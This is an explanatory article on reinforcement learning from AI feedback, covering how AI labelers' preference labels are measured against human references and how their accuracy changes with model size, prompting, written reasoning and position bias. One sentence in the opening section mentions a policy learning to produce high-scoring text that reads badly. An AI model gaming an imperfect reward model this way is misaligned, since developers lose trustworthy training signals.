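# How the accuracy of AI feedback changes with model size

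## What AI-feedback labels are and how their accuracy is measured

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method for training language models. One language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these picks to train another model. RLAIF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better response. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers want to know how often a model's picks match people's, and whether a larger model's picks match more often.

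RLHF starts with a supervised baseline, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two responses to a prompt. A human rater marks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

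The labels then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A score gap of zero means a probability of 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. In the last stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the supervised baseline, because the reward model is imperfect and the policy can start producing high-scoring text that reads badly.

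In RLAIF, a language model, here called the labeler, replaces the human rater as the source of labels, and the later stages can stay the same. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, using 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 labeler comparisons for harmlessness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used labeler comparisons alone on three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and estimated the cost at less than a tenth of that of human annotation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude models use the company's written principles to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses.

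Human judgement still enters the process, but mostly through the instructions given to the AI labeler. The labeler's biases matter more than an individual rater's because it applies them to every pair, while the differing biases of many human raters partly cancel out.

### How a labeler makes one label

Bai and colleagues' procedure for harmlessness runs as follows.

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt that invites harmful behavior.
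2. A program draws one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks which response is less harmful and tells the labeler to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more probably say.
3. The program fills in a template. It opens with a request to consider a conversation between a human and an assistant, followed by the conversation, the principle, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The last line is unfinished: "The answer is:". A few worked examples in the same format stand in front of all this.
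4. The labeler computes how probable each continuation is, and the program reads off the probabilities of (A) and (B).
5. The program rescales the two numbers so that they add up to one.

Suppose the labeler gives (A) a probability of 0.54 and (B) 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other continuations. Dividing each by their sum of 0.90 gives 0.6 and 0.4. This pair of numbers is a soft label. A hard label would record only that (A) won. Training the reward model on the hard label pushes the two scores apart without limit, whereas training on the soft label moves them toward a gap of about 0.4.

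Lee and colleagues used nearly the same method. Their prompt opens with rating instructions. The short version essentially asks which response is better, and the long version resembles the guidelines human annotators get. The answer tokens are "1" and "2" instead of letters. Because labelers tend to favor a response based on its position in the prompt, they ran every pair twice, switching the order the second time, and averaged the results. Both groups tried having the labeler write out its reasoning before it answers.

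### From labels to an accuracy figure

Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the labeler's choice matches a reference choice. Lee and colleagues, who call it AI labeler alignment, write it as

z = (1/D) × Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ]

D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the labeler gives to response j of pair i, and hᵢ is the response that the human preferred. The argmax picks whichever response has the higher probability, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Here is a made-up set of five pairs:

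| Pair | Soft label (A, B) | Labeler's choice | Human's choice | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | A | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.70 | B | B | 1 |
| 4 | 0.52, 0.48 | A | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.95 | B | B | 1 |

Four of the five labels match, so accuracy is 80%. Accuracy counts the nearly even label on pair 4 the same as the confident label on pair 5, so it ignores some of the information that soft labels give the reward model. Random guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 points above chance.

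Now suppose two more people look at pair 2 and both prefer A. If the majority's choice counts as the correct label, the labeler scores 100% on the same outputs.

### Whose choice counts as correct

Published accuracy figures rest on three kinds of reference label, and they are not interchangeable.

Bai and colleagues tested labelers on 438 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers wrote themselves. The first 221 came from earlier work, where the researchers had ranked each pair for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models had come to score well over 90% on those, so they added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. When someone writes a pair with a better answer in mind, the label has little random noise, so a good labeler can score close to 100%. But the score measures agreement with one small group's view of good behavior.

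Lee and colleagues used ordinary preference datasets, in which the reference is typically one hired rater's choice. The response pairs in these datasets are more like those a labeler is given in training, because models wrote the responses and nobody deliberately made one better than the other. Many pairs are close in quality, and another rater might well have chosen differently.

The two kinds can also conflict. In some of Anthropic's 217 harder pairs, an evasive response is counted as worse than a harmless response that engages with the question. In its earlier data collection, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers only for the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues think this produced many labels that favored evasive responses. Lee and colleagues took their harmless-dialogue pairs from that earlier collection. A labeler that rates evasive responses lower would therefore score better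 on Anthropic's harder pairs but probably worse on Lee and colleagues' pairs.

The third option is to pool the labels of several raters, usually by majority or median. Pooling removes some of the noise, but it cannot correct for a poor choice of raters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the average scores of two panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04, or almost none, with five crowdworkers. The model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size), and smaller models did no better with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random. Both panels passed the standard reliability check, so a correction for rater noise would not have revealed the problem. The experts had seen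 each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, so some of the gap may come from the procedure rather than expertise. Either way, a model's agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were.

### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

When the reference is a single rater's choice, even a perfect labeler falls short of 100%, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose each pair has a truly better response, every rater finds it with probability p, and raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 75% of the time, then

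p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

and p is about 0.85. A labeler that never erred would match a rater's choices only 85% of the time. A labeler that is right with probability a, and whose errors are independent of the rater's, gets a measured accuracy of

m = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

On these assumptions, a labeler that scores 78% (m = 0.78) picks the better response about 90% of the time (a ≈ 0.90).

The same arithmetic shows what pooling does. A majority of three such raters is right 94% of the time, so every score rises:

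| | Match with one rater | Match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labeler | 85% | 94% |
| Labeler that is right 90% of the time | 78% | 85% |
| Another human rater | 75% | 81% |

Figures are comparable only within a column, though people often compare across them. A labeler that scores 85% against pooled labels is 10 points above the 75% rate at which two people agree, but only 4 points above the 81% that a person would score against the same pooled labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) built a fairer human baseline by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person's ratings with the pooled ratings of the others. On three software engineering benchmarks, the best model from each original study fell below this baseline overall.

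The 85% figure depends on the assumption that every pair is equally noisy. If half of the pairs were obvious to everyone and raters chose at random on the other half, two raters would still agree 75% of the time, but the best possible labeler would also score 75%. With independent errors, the ceiling lies between 75% and 85%.

Data in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) suggest that the true figure can be near the upper end of the range. Lee and colleagues later used the summary comparisons from this OpenAI project. The project's hired raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs with enough shared labels, taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to 78% if all pairs were equally noisy, and would not have risen if all the disagreement came from pairs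 on which raters were effectively flipping a coin.

The assumption that the labeler's errors are independent of the raters' errors is harder to defend. If both favor long summaries, they will agree on some wrong answers, and the correction will overstate the labeler's accuracy. Raters and labeler can also have systematically different preferences, which no noise correction will remove. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) compared users' votes on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports with the choices of three language models. The users picked the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the models did on average, while the models tended to prefer analyses with more tool calls and generated files.

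Recent papers make similar corrections under the same condition. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy under human grading from the rate at which human and machine labels agree. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a judge's true error rates from known human error rates if the judge's and human's errors are independent given the correct answer.

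The ceiling on measured accuracy also varies with the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, asked whether a response broke a given rule, a yes/no question. People agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with a model judge 86.7% of the time. If each person erred equally often, the ceiling on this task would be about 94%.

Lee and colleagues compared their best labeler's 78% accuracy on summaries with a human agreement rate of 73–77%, taken from Stiennon and colleagues, and concluded that the labeler does well in absolute terms. The two figures cover different pairs. Stiennon's raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues kept only pairs with scores of 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the rater was sure. The human figures include pairs at all confidence levels, except those on which someone expressed indifference. They also cover only summaries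 written by a single model with 1.3 billion parameters. The 73–77% range combines two different measures, since the 77% is agreement between raters and researchers and the 73% is agreement among the researchers.

People very likely agree more often on the confident pairs that Lee and colleagues kept. In Stiennon's data, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. If people agree on 80% of the confident pairs, the ceiling rises to 89% and the labeler's 78% corresponds to a true accuracy of 86%. If they agree on 85%, the ceiling is 92% and the true accuracy is 83%. The labeler is still good, but these numbers don't support the claim that it matches or beats human agreement.

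### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

An accuracy of 90% on Bai and colleagues' 438 pairs has a margin of error of ±2.8 points. Lee and colleagues kept 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, and an accuracy of 78% on 3,000 pairs has a margin of ±1.5 points. The margin for the difference between two labelers is wider, about ±4 points when both score near 90% on separate sets of 438 pairs. Testing both labelers on the same pairs usually narrows this margin, because both are then scored on the same hard cases.

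Human agreement rates also have margins of error, which are often larger. Stiennon and colleagues report 73% ± 4% agreement among researchers. Error bars in their paper show one standard error, and if this figure does too, the 95% range is about 65% to 81%. The human agreement rate in *EUDAIMONIA* is based on 90 comparisons, so its margin is at least ±6 points, and the two-point gap between people and the model judge could easily be due to chance.

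## How accuracy changes with the size of the labeler

Larger labelers usually match the reference choice more often than smaller ones. Among small models, a tenfold increase in size can add ten percentage points or more to accuracy. Above about 30 billion parameters, the same increase adds little, and the choice of model family matters more.

### The 2022 test and its forecast

Before training anything on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could recognize the better of two responses. They gave pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters (52B) their 438 researcher-written comparisons as multiple-choice questions. About half of the comparisons were older and easier than the rest. The baseline was a reward model that Anthropic had trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels. The reward model got a comparison right if it gave the better response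 the higher score.

Larger labelers were more accurate, but at 52B parameters they were still less accurate than the reward model. The larger ones came closer when they wrote out their reasoning first. Bai and colleagues predicted from this trend that models larger than 52B would be competitive with reward models trained on human feedback. They published the results as curves without a table, so they gave no exact figure for the remaining gap.

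The combined score also hides how hard the new comparisons were. A labeler that scores 95% on the older half and 80% overall gets only about 65% on the new half.

The reward model is a weaker benchmark than it looks, because the crowdworkers whose labels trained it favored the evasive answers that some of the harder comparisons penalize. A reward model that had learned their preferences perfectly would get those comparisons wrong, and every 22 such errors would lower its accuracy by five percentage points. This makes the forecast easier to meet, because a labeler could match the reward model by sharing the researchers' view of evasiveness, without being any better at spotting harm.

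Two other tests avoid this problem because they don't involve choosing between responses. In one, models judged whether the assistant's behavior in 254 conversations was harmful or ethical. In the other, they sorted 287 conversations into nine types of harm, where random guessing would score about 11%. Larger models did better on both. But a labeler can recognize an obviously harmful conversation and still be poor at choosing between two harmless replies.

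### How much each increase in size adds

Lee and colleagues measured how a labeler's size affects its accuracy on summarization, using three versions of Google's PaLM 2 model. The extra-small version (XS) matched the human choice on 62.7% of pairs, the small one (S) on 73.8% and the large one (L) on 78.0%. Both increases are much larger than the sampling error for 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. Smaller labelers also showed more position bias, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

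Google did not disclose the models' parameter counts, so these three points show that accuracy rises with size, but not how much it rises for a given increase in size. The second gain, from S to L, may be smaller because returns diminish or because S and L are closer in size than XS and S.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, found that accuracy rose with the grader's compute. Each grader was a language model that judged whether a statement about a single response was true, for example that it contained a short apology or that its language was judgmental. The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand and tested four graders. The three smaller ones took about 0.001%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the largest one's compute. From smallest to largest, the graders were 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% accurate.

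Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in compute gives the gain per tenfold increase:

| Step | Increase in compute | Gain in accuracy | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small to small | 100 times | 24.3 points | 12.1 points |
| Small to medium | 5 times | 6.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Medium to large | 200 times | 18.8 points | 8.2 points |

The first figure is probably too high. The smallest grader scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, so part of the next larger grader's gain only brought accuracy up to chance. Measured from 50%, the first gain is 9 points per tenfold increase in size, about the same as the other two.

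The steady gain over five orders of magnitude of compute may not carry over to preference labels. Whether a response contains an apology is close to a matter of fact, so a good grader can approach 100%. Mu and colleagues also tuned the grading prompts by hand on the same 518 responses, which probably raised the scores. Compute also differs from model size because it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If developers increase the two together, ten times the compute produces a model only about three times as large.

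### Why fine-tuned labelers gain less from size

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) found a much shallower trend in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They replaced a small model's last layer with one that outputs a single score, then trained the whole model on human preference labels, normally for 30% of a dataset. The resulting labeler, in effect a small reward model, chose between the responses in each remaining pair by comparing their scores. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, average accuracy rose from 62.5% at 0.5B parameters to 65.7% at 7B, which is less than 3 points per tenfold increase in size.

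There are three plausible explanations:

- Fine-tuning may supply what size otherwise would.
- Noisy reference labels may cap the score.
- The range of sizes may be too narrow to show a large gain.

A larger study makes it possible to weigh them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested 21 labelers on 11,765 response pairs from 17 public datasets. Nine of the datasets have human labels, two have AI labels, and six are benchmarks with their own criteria for the better response. For some labelers, the researchers also measured accuracy after fine-tuning on other pairs from the same datasets. Here are the results for three sizes of Qwen3.5, a newer generation of the same family:

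| | 4B | 9B | 27B | Gain from 4B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 7.0 points |
| After fine-tuning | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 2.7 points |

Fine-tuning helped the smallest model most and cut the gain from size by more than half, to about 3 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is close to the Qwen2.5 trend. The models and test pairs are the same in both rows, so this is good evidence for the first explanation. Fine-tuning does not always work this well, though. It raised the accuracy of Llama-4-Scout, a 109B model, by only 1.6 points, to 68.5%.

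Label noise probably contributes too. One of the datasets Afzali and colleagues used is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labeled dialogue data. On 1,000 test pairs from it, none of the 21 labelers in *JudgeProfile* scored above 64.2% as released. Cao and colleagues also tried a lighter adjustment, in which they had each labeler compare the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail, and fitted the weight of each quality to the dataset's labels. Even then, the best score was 67.9%. If the practical limit is near 70%, a small labeler that already scores 62.5% has little room to improve.

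The narrow range of model sizes explains the least, because Qwen3.5 gained 11.5 points without fine-tuning over a similar range. Its sizes ran from 2B to 27B, a factor of 13.5, while Qwen2.5's differ by a factor of 14.

### Where the gains level off

The full results in *JudgeProfile* cover labelers with 0.8B to 2.8 trillion (2.8T) parameters. The table shows their accuracy on all 17 datasets combined, on RewardBench 2 (a benchmark with its own criteria for which response is better) and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

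| Labeler | Total parameters | All datasets | RewardBench 2 | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% | 48.3% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 59.3% | 67.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 63.8% | 89.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7B | 58.7% | 65.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7% | 88.4% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 14B | 64.5% | 80.4% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24B | 65.2% | 82.1% | 60.6% |
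| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26B | 69.2% | 88.9% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27B | 67.2% | 81.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 70.8% | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 71.6% | 93.5% | 61.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30B | 69.2% | 93.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 71.6% | 94.0% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32B | 65.3% | 82.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109B | 66.9% | 85.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 69.0% | 93.7% | 63.7% |
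| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 291B | 67.2% | 85.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 69.1% | 94.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400B | 67.5% | 87.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7T | 69.8% | 89.4% | 62.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8T | 72.7% | 94.4% | 64.2% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy occurs among the smaller models. The smallest model is no better than chance, partly because the study counts unreadable verdicts as errors. Qwen3.5 gains 16 points between 0.8B and 4B and another 7 between 4B and 27B. The 122B and 397B versions score slightly lower than the 27B version.

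Some of this leveling off comes from how people count parameters. The two largest Qwen3.5 models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The endings A10B and A17B in their names mean that 10 billion and 17 billion parameters are active. The seven Qwen3.5 models rank in the same order by active parameters as by accuracy. This pattern doesn't hold across families, since Gemma-4-26B has only 4 billion active parameters but beats Qwen3.5-4B by more than 5 points.

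Accuracy now varies as much among models of similar size as among very large ones. The eight labelers between 24B and 32B range from 65.2% to 71.6%, and the seven above 100B range from 66.9% to 72.7%. Gemma-4-31B beats all of those seven except Kimi-K3, which has about 90 times as many parameters and scores only 1.1 points higher. Someone choosing a labeler would do well to try a recent model of about 30B before paying for a much larger one. However, Cao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to screen the response pairs, which may have favored that model or related models.

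Measured accuracy depends as much on the reference labels as on the model. The best labelers reach about 94% on RewardBench 2, but every labeler from 9B upward scores between 59% and 64% on Anthropic's dialogue pairs. Accuracy would look almost flat across model sizes if it were measured only on the dialogue pairs, even though the same models differ clearly on RewardBench 2.

On summary pairs from the OpenAI project that Lee and colleagues drew on, Kimi-K3 scores 72.9%, below the 78.0% that PaLM 2 L scored in 2023. PaLM 2 L is very unlikely to be the better labeler. The choice of pairs also explains its higher score. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, and Cao and colleagues describe no such filter. Kimi-K3's score is close to the 72% rate at which the project's own raters agreed with one another.

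### Training and model generation beside size

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) studies decision models, which answer a fixed question with probabilities and write no text. One family of small models, Kev, comes in 0.8B, 4B and 9B versions, built on Qwen3.5 base models and trained on data that contained no human preferences. Choosing between two responses, they scored 54.0%, 66.6% and 69.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a labeler can pick the correct answer. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, they scored 48.4%, 71.8% and 74.7%. On a version of RewardBench 2 with four responses, where guessing earns 25%, they scored 32.7%, 57.3% and 58.0%.

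Accuracy is much higher with the 4B labeler than with the 0.8B labeler on all three benchmarks. The 9B labeler scores at most 3 points higher than the 4B, which is within sampling error on test sets of 300 to 419 items.

Subramanian also tested the 4B base model without Kev's training. It scored 49.9% on LLMBar, 22 points below the trained model of the same size. Training added about 6 points on JudgeBench, but the untrained model did slightly better on RewardBench 2. Three other decision models in the study have 27B parameters each, yet they scored 64.0%, 87.1% and 88.3% on LLMBar.

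Written reasoning can also matter more than size. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it answered directly and 84.0% when it could reason first, which is about what OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 scored without reasoning. In *JudgeProfile*, the same 4B model scored 81.2% on JudgeBench, while the 400B Llama-4-Maverick scored 66.9%. Judging by its score, the 4B model probably reasoned before answering there too, so some of the differences between families in the long table may come from reasoning.

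Newer generations have also become more accurate without getting much larger. Gemma-4-31B scores 4.4 points higher than Gemma-3-27B across the 17 datasets. Qwen3.5-9B beats the older DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B with less than a third of the parameters.

### Did the 2022 forecast hold?

None of these later studies repeated the 438 comparisons with a reward model alongside, so the evidence is indirect. The forecast seems to have held for tests with a clear better answer. On the original RewardBench, which, like Anthropic's test, has a deliberate better answer, recent labelers of 27B and above mostly score about 92% or 93%. Fitting the 87 weights to the benchmark's own labels did not raise the average of the 21 labelers. But the forecast was that models above 52B would perform this well, and models of about half that size now do. Bai and colleagues extrapolated from one generation of models, and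 later generations improved at every size.

The forecast is less accurate when the goal is to reproduce a particular dataset's choices. Across the 17 datasets, a fine-tuned 4B model (72.9%) about matches Kimi-K3 as released (72.7%), and a fine-tuned 27B model beats Kimi-K3 by 3 points. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels from the target dataset can improve accuracy more than making the model several hundred times larger.

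The table below collects the size comparisons. Accuracy figures run from the smallest labeler to the largest.

| Study | Task | Reference label | Labeler sizes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two responses, 438 pairs | Researchers' own ranking | Up to 52B | Rises with size, still below the reward model at 52B |
| Bai and colleagues | Harmful or ethical, 254 conversations | Harmful or ethical | Up to 52B | Rises with size |
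| Bai and colleagues | Type of harm, 287 conversations | One of nine types | Up to 52B | Rises with size |
| Lee and colleagues | Better of two summaries, 3,000–4,000 pairs | One rater's confident choice | PaLM 2 XS, S, L (parameters undisclosed) | 62.7%, 73.8%, 78.0% |
| Mu and colleagues | True or false statements about one response, 518 responses | Researchers' labels | 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 100% of largest model's compute | 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8%, 93.6% |
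| Afzali and colleagues | Better of two responses, after fine-tuning | Human preferences | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 62.5% to 65.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Better of two responses, 11,765 pairs | Human, AI and benchmark labels | 21 models, 0.8B to 2.8T | 47.9% to 72.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Same pairs, after fine-tuning | Same labels | Qwen3.5, 4B, 9B, 27B | 72.9%, 73.5%, 75.7% |
| Subramanian | JudgeBench, 350 pairs | Correct answer | Kev, 0.8B, 4B, 9B | 54.0%, 66.6%, 69.1% |
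| Subramanian | LLMBar, 419 pairs | Response that follows the instruction | Kev, 0.8B, 4B, 9B | 48.4%, 71.8%, 74.7% |
| Subramanian | RewardBench 2, best of four, 300 items | Benchmark label | Kev, 0.8B, 4B, 9B | 32.7%, 57.3%, 58.0% |

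## How prompts, written reasoning and bias change accuracy

A labeler's accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt, whether the labeler is asked to reason first, and the order of the two responses. Some of these effects vary with the labeler's size. In Google's tests, the largest PaLM 2 labeler was 15 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, while most changes to the prompt moved accuracy by less than three points. Written reasoning can add much more in recent models.

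### Written reasoning

To collect a chain of thought, Lee and colleagues first prompted the labeler to explain which response was better. They then added its explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as usual. The table shows how this and other changes affected the accuracy of PaLM 2 L.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
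| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Basic, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, two examples, with reasoning | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |

With the basic prompt, written reasoning raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task. With detailed instructions, it added 0.6 points on summaries and almost nothing on dialogue. These gains are close to the smallest the test could detect. If two prompts led to different choices on 10% of 3,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about ±1.1 points.

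Bai and colleagues found that written reasoning clearly improved accuracy on their 438 comparisons, but mainly in their larger models. The smaller models of 2022 probably wrote reasoning too poor to be useful.

More recent results show the opposite pattern. Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B and the much more capable GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B, direct | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | GPT-5.6, direct | GPT-5.6, reasoning |
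|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| LLMBar | 67.3% | 84.7% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| RewardBench 2, best of four | 72.3% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

With written reasoning, the small model gained 13 to 18 points and GPT-5.6 gained 2 to 9. The small model may have gained more because developers now train even small models to reason at length, and because GPT-5.6 had less room to improve. The gains may not carry over to preference data. A labeler can work out the correct answer in a JudgeBench pair, but reasoning can't reveal which of two acceptable replies a particular rater liked. Reasoning is also slow. The 4B model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B, a model of the same size that writes no text.

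### Averaging several explanations

A labeler can write a different explanation each time, so researchers can sample several and average the resulting probabilities. Bai and colleagues got a small further gain from averaging five. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random.

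The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues' 78.0% came from a single greedy explanation, in which the labeler always takes the most probable next token. Moving to 16 samples therefore both added averaging and replaced the greedy text with more random text. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, which suggests that the randomness lowered accuracy. In one example, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the explanation at temperature 1.0 credited one summary with a detail that only the other contained.

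Bai and colleagues presumably started from one sampled explanation, so averaging was the only change. The accuracy of a single sampled explanation from PaLM 2 L would settle the question, but Lee and colleagues report only averaged scores. Four samples did about as well as 16, so taking more would probably not have closed the gap. One greedy answer is the sensible baseline for any averaging scheme.

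### Instructions, examples and reference answers

Giving the labeler detailed instructions that define coherence, accuracy and coverage raised its accuracy on summaries by 1.3 points. Detailed instructions made no real difference on helpfulness.

Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on one task and lowered it on the others. Two examples raised harmlessness accuracy from 69.4% to 72.1%, the largest gain from any prompt in the study. On summaries, eight examples lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 69.8%. An unlucky choice of example does not seem to be the reason, because when Lee and colleagues ran the one-example prompt ten times with different random examples, the best run only equaled the 76.1% of the prompt without examples. They suspect that the labeler already understood summarization and helpfulness, so the examples were a distraction. Harmlessness may depend more on what the raters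 counted as harmful, which examples can show.

Weaker labelers benefit more from a prompt that breaks the task into parts. When Subramanian replaced a single question with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response, Kev-4B improved from 71.8% to 81.1% on LLMBar. The five strongest decision models gained almost nothing from checklists. A short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 helped even more on JudgeBench, where it raised Kev-4B from 66.6% to 88.0%. The added accuracy comes from the stronger model, and it depends on the question having a correct answer. On RewardBench 2, reference answers lowered the best decision model's score from 87.0% to 81.8%.

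Listing criteria in a prompt leaves their weighting to the labeler. Cao and colleagues gave four labelers the six qualities that best predicted each dataset's labels. For three of the four labelers, asking about each quality separately and fitting the weights to the labels gave higher accuracy than listing the qualities in the prompt, and for the fourth the two methods tied.

Other text in the context can also affect a label. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in a conversation significantly shifted the judgments of 10 of 12 models, mostly toward the tone of those messages. Larger models usually shifted less, although Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more than the smaller Flash on partial data. Developers can avoid this problem by labeling each pair in a new conversation.

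### Position bias

Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted how often the labeler chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so on 18% of pairs, S on 21% and XS on 56%, compared with 50% expected from random choice. When L chose the same position twice, it was the first position 94% of the time. For S it was the second position 91% of the time, and for XS 99%. Because the direction of the bias differs between labelers, researchers have to measure it for each one.

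Averaging the two results can cancel this bias. Suppose a labeler slightly prefers response A but strongly favors the second slot. It gives A a probability of 0.18 when A comes first and 0.92 when A comes second. The average is 0.55, so the label correctly goes to A.

This works for a bias of any strength, provided that the slot always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Let c be the labeler's log-odds for A from content alone, b the advantage of the second slot, and σ the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Then

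½[σ(c + b) + σ(c − b)] > ½ exactly when c > 0

The average always falls on the side that the content favors, but it is less confident than an unbiased label. In the example, c is 0.5 and b is 2, and A would have received 0.62 without the bias. Real labelers may not be this regular, and asking twice doubles the computation.

### How much of the size trend position bias could explain

PaLM 2 XS was both the least accurate labeler and the most inconsistent one. A rough calculation shows how the two could be related. Let z be overall accuracy, s the share of inconsistent pairs and g the accuracy of the averaged label on those pairs. Accuracy on the remaining pairs is then

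(z − gs) / (1 − s)

If the averaged label is no better than chance on inconsistent pairs, g is 50%. The table also shows two less pessimistic assumptions.

| Labeler | Overall accuracy | Inconsistent pairs | Accuracy on the rest, g = 50% | g = 55% | g = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 78.9% | 72.5% | 66.1% |

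With g at 50%, XS is nearly as accurate as S when it is consistent. If XS had been inconsistent on only 21% of pairs, like S, it would have scored 72.8%. Inconsistency would then account for about 10 of the 11 points between XS and S, but only about 1 of the 4 points between S and L.

The result for XS depends heavily on the value assumed for g. Inconsistency explains about 6 of the 11 points if g is 55%, but only 2 if it is 60%. The averaging formula gives a reason to expect g to be above 50%, since a steady bias leaves the content preference intact. However, Lee and colleagues ran this test with written reasoning, which tends to push probabilities close to 0 or 1. Two opposite answers then average to almost exactly one half, and any small difference left may carry little information.

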